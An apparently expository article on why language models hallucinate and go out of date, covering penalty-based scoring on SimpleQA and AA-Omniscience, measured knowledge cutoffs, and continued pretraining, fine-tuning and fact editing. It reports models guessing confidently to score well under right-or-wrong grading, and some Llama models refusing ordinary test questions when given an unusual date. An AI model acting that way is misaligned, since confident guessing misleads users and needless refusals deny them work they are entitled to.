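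A third argument in the same paper is more relevant to real models. A model of limited size can't store unlimited arbitrary facts exactly, so it must compress them, which introduces mistakes. The model could still decline to give a fact it lacks, provided it can tell which facts it lacks. The question-and-answer program can do this perfectly because it has a list, but a neural network has only fallible signals, such as the familiar-name features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The counterexample doesn't show that those signals can be made reliable.

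### Why right-or-wrong scoring favours a guess

After pretraining, developers could in principle train a model to decline whenever it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the standard tests discourage this, because most give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. An answer with probability q of being right then earns q points on average, and "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing scores higher on average whenever q is above zero. Even a birthday picked at random earns an average of 1/365 of a point. The paper states this formally as Observation 1: whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer, abstaining is never the best response to a right-or-wrong grader.

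To see how common such grading is, they examined ten tests from well-known leaderboards, including multiple-choice science questions, competition mathematics and software repair. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores answers to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" would probably score 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair answer containing hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

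The effect appears in a comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues ran the comparison once with the questions alone and once with an added statement that only correct answers earn credit and that the model should therefore always make its best guess.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
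| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, instructed to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, instructed to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without an instruction to guess, o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both are told to guess, GPT-5-mini ranks higher. GPT-5-mini had mostly been right to abstain. When it had to guess, its share of right answers rose by only 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9, so roughly one extra guess in eleven was correct.

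This comparison shows the flaw in the scoring, but it is weaker evidence that the scoring causes models to guess. Kalai and his co-authors argue that developers choose the data, designs and training methods that score best on tests, which makes their models more likely to guess. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by comparing a model trained on right-or-wrong scores with one trained on scores that penalize wrong answers. OpenAI also released GPT-5-mini, which abstains on most SimpleQA questions, while leaderboards still rewarded guessing, so a developer willing to accept a lower score can evidently resist the incentive.

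### Stating what an error costs

Their remedy is to take points away for wrong answers and to include the rule in the question. The model should answer only if its confidence is above a target t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability q of being right then has an expected score of

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when q is greater than t.

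| Target t | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

A model that is 80% sure should therefore answer at the first two targets and abstain at the third. The preprint mistakenly lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75. The formula gives 3, which matches the *Nature* version. With a penalty of 2, answering would be worthwhile at any confidence above two thirds.

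Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. Several Indian entrance exams use or have used them, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. The proposal is new in that it would state the penalty in each question, and would do so in mainstream tests. Specialised tests of hallucination already exist, but Kalai and colleagues expect them to have little effect while the far more numerous ordinary tests still reward guessing. No single level of caution is best for every test, so developers have to guess how cautious to make a model if the penalty is hidden. Stating the penalty lets the same model guess in an exam and hold back elsewhere.

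In February 2026 they tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, again with SimpleQA. They also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. With the plain questions, this check lowered accuracy for all four models, from 71% to 61% for Gemini and from 49% to 36% for Grok, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With the scoring rule stated, the check raised the average score at every penalty they tried, including zero.

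That last result is less striking than it sounds. With a penalty of zero, the models were not supposed to abstain, so the researchers replaced the check with a prompt to choose the better of the two answers. With a penalty of 1, the check improved scores even when the question didn't mention the penalty, from 0.43 to 0.52 for Gemini. The models without the check provide clearer evidence that stating the rule helps. When the question gave the penalty of 1, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok's from 0.02 to 0.22, so these models adjust to the stakes, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check and would have done better by declining every question.

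Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing will remain a problem even if models become more accurate or can search the web, because some questions have no findable answer, such as a birthday that nobody has published. When a search turns up nothing useful, right-or-wrong scoring still favours a guess. They acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence target. A test with an unstated penalty is closer to ordinary use, and could check whether a model treats a mistake about an elevator's capacity as worse than one about an acronym without being told. Sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" also leaves out partial hedges such as "I would guess", and works poorly for a biography with thirty claims.

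### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis built its closed-book test, AA-Omniscience, around a penalty for wrong answers. Jackson and colleagues cite the argument about incentives as one reason for this design. The questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent writes them from authoritative sources, then revises or discards those that are ambiguous or too easy. For instance, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for the 2020 Privy Council case. The agent also checks that the questions are hard enough by trying them on models from several companies.

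Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, so the grader should mark "25" as partly correct and "28.0" as incorrect.

With c correct, p partly correct and i incorrect answers and a abstentions, the net score is

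100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

The paper calls this the Omniscience Index. It runs from −100 to 100. Its penalty of 1 corresponds to a confidence target of 50%. But as Jackson and his co-authors describe it, the instruction to decline when unsure contains no number. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions the model doesn't get right.

In the launch results from November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. In the following table, the shares of wrong answers, Claude 4.1 Opus's hallucination rate and the other three models' net scores are calculated from the published figures.

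| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 49% | about 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | about 39% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about 22% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | about 49% | about −10 |

Claude 4.1 Opus came first because it answered fewer questions wrongly than the two models that knew slightly more. Haiku had a much lower hallucination rate but knew too little to benefit from it. Jackson and colleagues note the oddity that a model that declined every question would have had a net score of 0 and come fourth. No model came close to declining every question; the most cautious attempted 42% of them, and the next most cautious 65%.

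A model can have high accuracy and still have a high hallucination rate. In Artificial Analysis's December 2026 results for v1.1, Claude Fable 5.2 had an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, which means it answered 12% of the questions wrong. The derived hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it didn't get right, which is 12/21, or about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the rate could be between about 51% and 63%.

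Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 4%, so it gives wrong answers to at most about 4% of all questions. It must also answer considerably fewer questions correctly. Three settings of Claude Fable 5.2 have the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so Gemini 4 Carbon's net score can't be higher than that. With a 4% rate, this means it answered no more than about two thirds of the questions correctly.

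Which of the two is better depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose a hypothetical cautious model gets 60% of the questions right and has a 4% hallucination rate, so it gets 1.6% of all questions wrong. With the test's own penalty of 1, it scores 58, below Fable's 67. With a penalty of 3, the same answers would give the cautious model 55 and Fable 43, and with a penalty of 9, 46 and −29. This assumes that neither model changes its answers when the penalty rises. The SimpleQA experiment suggests that models do change them, though too little.

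The scores from 2025 and 2026 are not comparable because version 1.1, from October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it than on the original, so the change can't explain why the best net score rose from 4.8 to 67. But that increase doesn't measure how much models improved, and a model whose score fell between versions may not have become any worse.

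## How a model's facts go out of date

A model can learn a fact correctly and still be wrong about it later, because its weights stay the same after training while people change jobs and parliaments amend laws. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Temporal generalisation is how well a model handles text and questions from after its training period.

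Some facts change on a schedule. A person born on 1 March 1990 was 35 in January 2026 and 36 by April. Anyone who knows the birth date and today's date can work out the age without reading any news. But newspapers usually print the age itself, as in "the 35-year-old striker", and a model that learned the phrase will be wrong about the player's age within a year.

Other facts change because of an event. Jacinda Ardern became prime minister of New Zealand in late 2017, and a model whose training text ended that September could not have calculated that she would.

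When laws and medical guidance are revised, the old wording usually survives in many documents. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, give an example from German tenancy law. Until the end of 2024, a tenant who objected to a notice of termination had to do so in a signed letter. Since 1 January 2025, an email has been enough. The old rule still governs objections made before that date, so a model needs both versions and the date of the objection.

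Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked Llama 3.1 70B for medical guidance on factory workers with a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre. The model answered from American standards, which have higher thresholds. Those standards may have been right for an American factory, but the answer did not mention that the EU had made 15 its new limit in February 2024.

### Measuring ageing with perplexity

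Researchers often measure temporal generalisation with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. For a text of N words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

Perplexity is the N-th root of 1 divided by the probability of the whole text, where N is the number of words. Suppose a model gives the three words of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is the same as if each word were one of four equally likely options. If the third word is instead a name that rarely appears in the training data, and the model gives it a probability of 1/512, the perplexity rises to 16.

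Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, trained two copies of a model with 287 million weights. The time-split copy's training text ended in September 2017. The control copy's text ran to the end of 2019 but left out enough older documents to keep the amount of text equal. The researchers then tested both copies on the same 24,000 documents, 1,000 from each month of 2018 and 2019. They ran this experiment on two collections of news and one of scientific abstracts.

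| Collection | Share of control text from 2018–19 | Control perplexity | Time-split perplexity | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT (news, 2007–2019) | 6.3% | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6% |
| CustomNews (news, 1969–2019) | 34.8% | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16% |
| arXiv (abstracts, 1986–2019) | 14.5% | 21.38 | 23.07 | 8% |

The rise was 6% on one collection of English news and 16% on another, so neither figure is a fixed rate at which news goes out of date. Lazaridou and colleagues attribute the larger rise, on CustomNews, to the amount of recent text in the control copy's training data, which was more than a third of the total.

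The perplexity gap between the two copies widened through the two years in all three collections. The researchers compared the copies within each month because some months have longer articles, which raises perplexity for any model. They found the same pattern in earlier test years, and a 15% rise in perplexity on German news. *TimeLMs* (2022) reports a similar pattern in informal writing, where a model trained on tweets up to early 2020 did as much as 13.68% worse on tweets from almost two years later.

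Common nouns accounted for most of the model's overall decline because they are so frequent, but its predictions of proper nouns and numbers worsened fastest. These included names such as Bolsonaro, Pompeo and Khashoggi, whose place in the news changed during the test period. A small average rise in error can therefore hide a large rise on names and numbers. Predictions about politics and sport also worsened faster than those about lifestyle.

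### Larger models and questions about office-holders

Lazaridou and colleagues trained a time-split model with 448 million weights, about 60% more than the first, to see whether a larger model would go out of date more slowly. Its perplexity was 5.5% lower, but the gap between it and the control copy grew about as fast as it had for the smaller model. By late 2019, the smaller model trained on recent text outperformed the larger one trained on old text on both news collections.

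Both models are tiny by current standards, so comparing them can't show how size affects ageing in general. However, in tests by Pęzik and colleagues, Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights, also does far worse on events after January 2025. More weights let a model store more of its training text, but that text doesn't cover events that happened after it was written.

Perplexity doesn't show directly whether a model will answer a question correctly, so Lazaridou and colleagues wrote 438 questions about 22 government roles in 11 countries, such as who was governor of Texas on 5 September 2019. They trained a separate model on news up to each year from 2012 to 2019, taught each one the question format with examples from 2011, and asked about 2019. Accuracy was substantially lower for models whose training text ended earlier. However, the model trained on news up to 2019 did slightly worse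 than the one that stopped at 2018. It seemed to mix up the American and Russian presidents, whose names often appeared together in 2019.

Older training text made no difference when the model could copy the answer from an article it was given. Lazaridou and colleagues tested this with 10,000 questions, each supplied with a news article from 2009. One article reports that a Liverpool court cleared the footballer Steven Gerrard, and the question asks whom the court cleared. A model trained on news to the end of 2008 and one trained on news to the end of 2009 both scored 0.47 on F1, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. The gap was only one year, compared with up to seven for the office-holders, so this test was easier on the older model.

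### New words and text in the context

A test on new words shows this effect within a single article. Lazaridou and colleagues picked 287 words that appeared at least 50 times in the test articles but were either missing from the training text or at least five times rarer there. The words included "Ardern" and "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a 2018 poisoning in England. The time-split model had a perplexity of about 110 on these words, compared with 22 on all words.

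The model's perplexity was 695 the first time such a word appeared in an article. The second time, it was 76 if the first mention was still in the model's 1,600-token memory of earlier text, and 2,719 if it was not.

The weights were the same in every case, so the difference came from whether the word already appeared in the text that the model could look back at. A single earlier mention there made the word about nine times easier to predict. Text placed in the context can therefore stand in for training, because the model can copy a name that its weights barely contain. The comparison with 2,719 is less reliable, because a mention drops out of view only in longer articles, which may differ in other ways. Copying a name is also easier than using a new fact in an argument, and 76 is still more than three times the figure for all words. Lazaridou and colleagues also tried updating the weights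 as new articles arrived, which slowed how quickly the model went out of date but did not prevent it.

### Questions about amended laws

The example about the tenant's email comes from a set of 312 questions on German federal law that Prior and colleagues published in May 2026. A language model wrote questions from dated versions of the statutes, and three people with legal training threw out more than half of what it wrote. In 115 questions, the correct answer depends on an amendment from after 1 November 2024. The researchers gave these to ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose training data ended earlier. Another language model marked the answers, and its marks agreed closely with a legal expert's on a sample of 192.

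| Share of the 115 questions | ChatGPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right outcome, no documents | 40% | 24% |
| Right version of the law, no documents | 14% | 5% |
| Fully correct reasoning, no documents | 0% | 0% |
| Declined to answer, no documents | 0% | 19% |
| Right outcome, with the statute in force on the date | 83% | 83–87% |

Prior and colleagues point out that many of the questions have only two possible outcomes, such as lawful or unlawful, so guessing would get about half of those right. Both models did worse than that, which suggests they were often applying the old rule, since the researchers had chosen cases where the old and new rules lead to different results. The researchers also instructed the models to reply with a fixed sentence if they lacked the information, but ChatGPT-5.1 never did.

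A model that knows the new law can make the opposite mistake and apply it to events that happened before it took effect. In another question, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver on 3 March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. The order was unlawful because the amendment allowing this didn't take effect until that August. Without documents, ChatGPT-5.2 reached the right outcome on 50% of such single-provision questions and Claude Opus 4.5 on 35%. A newer cutoff alone therefore doesn't make a model reliable on law, because the right version depends on when the events took place.

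*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes stale recall, in which a model gives an answer that used to be true, from confabulation, in which it makes one up. Of six open models, Llama 2 had the earliest cutoff and made the most errors of each kind. But more of the questions fell after its cutoff, so the counts don't show that it had a higher error rate on those questions.

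### Declared and measured cutoffs

A user who wants to know whether a model's facts are current can look up the developer's stated cutoff date or ask the model for one. LLMLagBench, which Pęzik and colleagues released in November 2025, compares both dates with the model's performance on 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. There are roughly seven questions for each week, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. The researchers rejected questions that a model could answer from older information, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021. A grading model scores each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm finds the dates at which the average score shifts abruptly.

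| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

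The cutoff dates that models give for themselves are the least reliable in the table. Several are a year or more too early, possibly because models learn about themselves from text written before they existed. The developers' dates are closer, but GPT-OSS-120B's score fell from 0.72 to 0.19 ten months before the cutoff its developer declared.

Some models lose knowledge in steps. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the steps reflect separate stages of training. But the scores of at least eleven models from nine companies drop in the second half of February 2023. A change in the questions, or in the web text that all the companies use, could explain this shared drop at least as well as separate training stages.

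A low score can also mean that a model declined to answer. After the last drop in each model's score, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions, Grok-4 77%, GPT-OSS-120B 32% and the small Gemma 3 4B 13%. Training a model to decline questions about recent events could make its measured cutoff look earlier than the actual end of its training data. A model that rarely declines, though, is more likely to give a user a false answer about last month's news.

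In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about financial facts for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. To avoid refusals, they make the model choose one of four answers. They fit the monthly accuracy with a line that starts level, slopes down and levels off again, and take the first month at the lower level as the boundary.

| Model | Released | Declared cutoff | Measured boundary |
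|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | February 2025 | February 2025 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | April 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |

The two OpenAI models reach their lower level after the declared date. The boundary marks the end of the decline, so it should come somewhat later than the last month a model knows well. Later training stages may also have added newer text. "Cutoff" can also mean two different things for the same model. Anthropic says Claude Haiku 4.5's reliable knowledge ends in February 2025 and its training data ends in July 2025.

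A model's accuracy can drop sharply at its knowledge boundary. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol for the quarterly earnings per share of 50 large American companies and accepted answers within five cents or 10%, whichever was larger. Sol was right 87% of the time for results published before its accuracy began to decline and 31% of the time for those published after the boundary. The accuracy of an older model, whose knowledge ended before either period, also fell by about nine percentage points, so the later figures were somewhat harder to guess.

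How recent a model's knowledge is also depends on the subject, so a single date can't describe all of it. Meta gives December 2023 as the cutoff for Llama 3.3 70B, and LLMLagBench puts its last drop in September 2023. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested the model on inflation rates, share prices and other American figures tied to specific dates, and its accuracy fell to the level of guessing after mid-2021. Far more web pages probably repeat a major news story than a single month's inflation rate.

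Models are also poor at identifying which facts about particular dates they can recall. GPT-5 answered 76% of these questions correctly but labeled only 38% of the facts as known. When it labeled a fact as unknown, its answer was still correct 61% of the time, compared with 27% for guessing.

### Why old text outnumbers new text

A model has less text to learn from about events shortly before its training cutoff than about older ones, because recent events have had only weeks, rather than years, to appear in articles, encyclopedias and court records.

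The way developers collect web pages adds to this imbalance. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured which month's versions a model predicted best, and called that month the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

For RedPajama, an open model, the effective cutoff was in mid-2019, although its training data included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. The researchers searched the training data and found that more than 80% of its Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. They identified two causes:

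- Developers take much of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive that publishes regular copies of the web. A copy from 2023 still contains many pages with Wikipedia text from as far back as 2016.
- Developers try to remove duplicates, but their software misses copies that differ only slightly, for example in spacing or citation numbers. Old versions have had more time to accumulate such copies.

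Developers can make a model favor a newer version of a text by repeating that version in the training data. The Pile, an older collection of training text, deliberately includes the March 2020 edition of Wikipedia three times, and Cheng and colleagues found that models trained on it predict the March 2020 versions best. When another team removed the repeats, the effective cutoff (the date of the versions a model predicts best) moved earlier. A model may give an outdated answer about a law or medical guideline even if it has seen the current version, because it has seen the old one many more times. Prior and colleagues cite a test of eight models on medical questions whose answers had changed, in which the models often gave the outdated answer for this reason.

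### Why a model may not know today's date

A model needs the current date to work out someone's age or judge whether its information is out of date. Its weights can't supply that date, so the software around the model has to put it in the context. Otherwise, the model relies on whatever date its training text suggests.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, looked for this default in two ways. The first uses grammar. Given "In 1960 there", a model should continue with "was", and given a future year, with "will". The first year for which present and future forms become more likely than past ones is the model's implied current year. Across 13 base models, it differed from the training cutoff by ten months on average.

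The second way is to ask the model what year it is. Before fine-tuning, the two OLMo 2 models studied gave years between 2011 and 2016 on average, with little confidence, although their training data ran to 2023. After fine-tuning, both answered 2023, the most common year in the fine-tuning data. If such a model were still in use in 2026, its answer would be three years out unless something in the context gave the date.

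Putting a date in the prompt only partly solves the problem. It changed the year that the models stated in 94.6% of cases, but changed the year implied by their grammar in only 1.7%. Models also use facts from after the stated date. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes models that were supposed to answer as if it were May 2015 but mentioned Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Telling models to "Use only information available before" a date worked better than "Assume today is" that date, and both instructions worked better before the question than after it. If the models reliably applied the date, the wording and position should matter much less. Qian and colleagues similarly found that telling GPT-5 to answer as of a past date cut the share of outcomes it claimed to know from 39% to 1% but hardly changed its accuracy.

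A wrong date in the prompt can itself make a model less accurate. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) reports that the standard prompt for some Llama models states a knowledge cutoff of December 2023 directly above today's date. When the researchers replaced today's date with certain others, such as one in 1941, the models refused to answer or questioned the date in 11–52% of responses to ordinary test questions. Four other model families have a similar pair of lines in their prompts, but only the Llama models lost a significant amount of accuracy through refusals.

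### Whether newer models age faster

Newer models' scores drop more on questions that closed after their release, at least partly because they score higher on earlier questions. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, gave models multiple-choice questions from forecasting contests, such as the range in which President Biden's approval rating would fall on 7 June 2024. A model's training data may have included the outcomes of questions that closed before its release, but the model had to predict the outcomes of later ones.

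The November 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 66% on questions from before its release and then lost 39% of that score, a larger drop than GPT-3.5 Turbo's. The smaller Llama 2 7B started at 27% and was still at 24% in July and August 2024. Despite its larger drop, GPT-4 scored 43% in those two months, more than any other model in the test.

Another weakness of the comparison is that Zhu and colleagues counted time from each model's release, not from its training cutoff. If a model's training data ended ten months before release, as with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, its score from before release already includes months after the cutoff. Those months lower that score, so the later drop looks smaller. A model with a shorter gap between cutoff and release will seem to age faster even if its knowledge fades in the same way.

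That gap has shrunk from about eight months for Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2025 to about four for Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in 2026. A new model now starts out with fresher facts, but its weights still contain nothing about what happens after its training ends.

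## Updating the model itself with new facts

A developer can add new facts to a model by changing its weights, so that the model doesn't need to search for them when it answers. The developer can make small updates as new text arrives, resume pretraining on a large amount of recent text, or rewrite one fact at a time. All three methods can damage what the model learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting when the loss is severe.

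### Small updates on a stream of text

The updating experiment by Lazaridou and colleagues used a method called dynamic evaluation. They put the test documents from 2018 and 2019 in date order. The model first predicted each document, which gave its score, and then trained on it:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α∇ℓ(Dₜ; θₜ)

Here θₜ stands for the weights before the update on document Dₜ. The gradient of the loss, ∇ℓ, shows how to change each weight to make the document more probable. The learning rate α sets the size of the step. The model predicted each document before training on it, so that training could not improve the document's score.

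| Perplexity on WMT news | Fixed weights | Updated weights |
|---|---|---|
| All words | 22.45 | 22.17 |
| New words | 109.73 | 66.26 |
| New words, first mention in an article | 694.95 | 357.40 |

The overall gain is only about 1%, partly because the new words make up less than 1% of the test text. On both news collections, the updates closed about a fifth of the gap to the control copy, which had trained on text from the test years. On scientific abstracts, the updated model overtook the control after about a week's worth of new text.

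Updating only the bias terms, constants the network adds at each layer, worked about as well. They account for 198,000 of the model's 287 million weights, yet updating them lowered perplexity on WMT to 22.16. The gains on the other two collections were slightly smaller than with a full update.

The updates also made the model worse at predicting older text. Its perplexity on documents from 2017 and earlier was higher than the original model's, and the difference was larger for earlier years.

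### Continued pretraining with old text mixed in

The usual protection against forgetting is replay, which mixes old text with the new. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested replay on 114 copies of the web from Common Crawl, dated May 2013 to July 2024. They pretrained a model with 3 billion weights on 110 billion tokens from the first copy, then trained it on each later one in turn. In one version, half of each round's tokens came from the newest copy and the other half came equally from all the earlier ones.

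They compared this with retraining from scratch about every two years. The table gives perplexity (lower is better) relative to a model retrained on text up to July 2024, converted from the paper's logarithmic scores.

| Training | Total tokens | Older months | Newest month |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | 440 billion | +8.5% | −1.1% |
| Half old text | 440 billion | +0.7% | +0.7% |
| Half old text, with a falling learning rate | 440 billion | −0.2% | +1.6% |
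| Retraining every two years | 1,160 billion | −0.3% | +3.8% |

Replay with a falling learning rate did as well as retraining when tested on older months, did better on the newest month, and used 2.6 times less computing power. Retraining scores poorly on the newest month because the latest retrained model can be almost two years old.

The best mix depends on the subject. Replay helped with mathematics but hurt with PyTorch, a programming library released in 2016, because much of the replayed text was older than the library. Replay mattered less for facts in Wikipedia, possibly because later copies of the web repeat them. Li and colleagues measured all these effects with perplexity because they found accuracy-based versions of their tests too noisy for models of this size.

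*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) continued the pretraining of six models on text from after their cutoffs and measured their accuracy. The models learned new facts, although the Llama models gained little. Accuracy on questions from before the cutoff rose for five of the six, and each model's average accuracy on thirteen other tasks stayed within 0.01 of the original. This is the most encouraging of the recent results because the models learned with little sign of forgetting.

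Replay requires old training text, which outside developers often can't get. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model can generate a substitute. A tiny model learned four tasks, such as sorting digits and adding numbers, one after another. Training it on examples it had generated of the earlier tasks eliminated forgetting. Ordinary knowledge is much harder to regenerate completely than exercises with three-digit numbers.

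Another approach updates fewer weights. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) reports learning new facts about as well as full fine-tuning does, with much less forgetting. The method adds a large memory to the network and changes only the entries that the new text uses most. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes rebuilding the method on a model with half a billion weights. The model forgot little, but its score on a medical exam rose by only 2.5 percentage points, less than with the methods that caused more forgetting.

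### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

A developer could also turn new facts into questions and answers and fine-tune a model on them. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects the facts a model already has. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question 170 times, using ten prompts with different worked examples, and counted a fact as unknown if every answer was wrong. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

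The test questions were closed-book, and their answers did not appear in the training sets. A fall in accuracy therefore means that the model has become worse at using what it learned in pretraining, which is what "hallucination" means in this study.

| Fine-tuning set | Accuracy at the best stopping point | Accuracy after full training |
|---|---|---|
| Facts the model sometimes got right | 43.6% | 43.2% |
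| Half known, half unknown | 43.0% | 38.8% |
| All unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% |

In the last case, accuracy on questions the original model had reliably answered correctly fell from 95.6% to 55.8% between the two points. The model learned unknown facts more slowly than known ones, and the damage grew as it learned the unknown ones. Stopping training early avoids most of the damage, but the model then learns few of the new facts.

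Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to the unknown half with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Of all the questions, it got 36% right and 22% wrong, compared with 43% right and 57% wrong before the change. It made far fewer errors but learned none of the new facts.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. In the smaller Qwen model, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell to 78%. Accuracy stayed stable when the training set contained only known facts.

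Learning a new fact seems to interfere with a model's stored facts about similar things. Kaplan and colleagues taught models facts about invented places, giving some places realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others random codes. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece led to errors about real cities such as Milan, but the random codes caused almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts. If the main cause of forgetting were a lack of storage space, or that training on unfamiliar answers teaches a model to guess, the codes should have done similar harm.

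Self-distillation, which adds a penalty whenever the model's output probabilities move away from those of an earlier copy, greatly reduced the loss of known facts. Accuracy on those facts fell by only about 2 percentage points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as without the penalty. The original effect appears to be real, and *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reproduces it too. But the effect no longer shows that learning new facts through fine-tuning must cause this much damage.

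### Editing a single fact

Knowledge editing tries to change one fact and leave everything else alone. ROME, a method from 2022, treats part of one layer as a lookup table and works in three steps:

1. It disrupts the subject's name inside the network, then restores internal states one at a time to see which ones bring back the right answer. This shows which layer to edit.
2. It records the vector k that reaches this part of the layer when the model reads the name, and computes an output vector v that would lead to the new answer.
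3. It changes the layer's weight matrix W so that k now produces v:

W_new = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here C summarises the inputs that this part of the network receives from ordinary text. Including it minimises how much the edit changes the response to those inputs. MEMIT (2023) extends the method to many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers.

Model editing had near-perfect success rates in early tests, but Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that the tests were too easy. Many of them fed the model the correct answer token by token as it responded, so an early mistake couldn't affect the rest of the answer. They also cut the output to the length of the correct answer. When a Llama 2 model had to answer normally, six editing methods succeeded an average of 38.5% of the time, compared with about 96% in the earlier kind of test.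 After 1,000 edits in a row, average success fell to about 10%.

Even a successful edit may leave a model's answers about related facts unchanged. *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) gives the example of Keir Starmer becoming prime minister of the United Kingdom. A model that learns this should also change its answers about the prime minister's birth year (now 1962) and party (now Labour). The new fact includes neither, so the model has to combine it with what it already knows about Starmer. Otherwise, it might name Starmer as prime minister in one answer and give the previous prime minister's birth year in the next.

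*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) and *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) measured the same problem with chains of facts.

| Test | Model and method | Answers given by the new fact | Answers that need another step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, ROME | 61.5% | 12.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B, MEMIT | 17.0–22.5% | 12.7% |
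| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B, training on the new sentence | 76.0% | 7.8% |
| Shi | Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuning | 97–100% | 30% |

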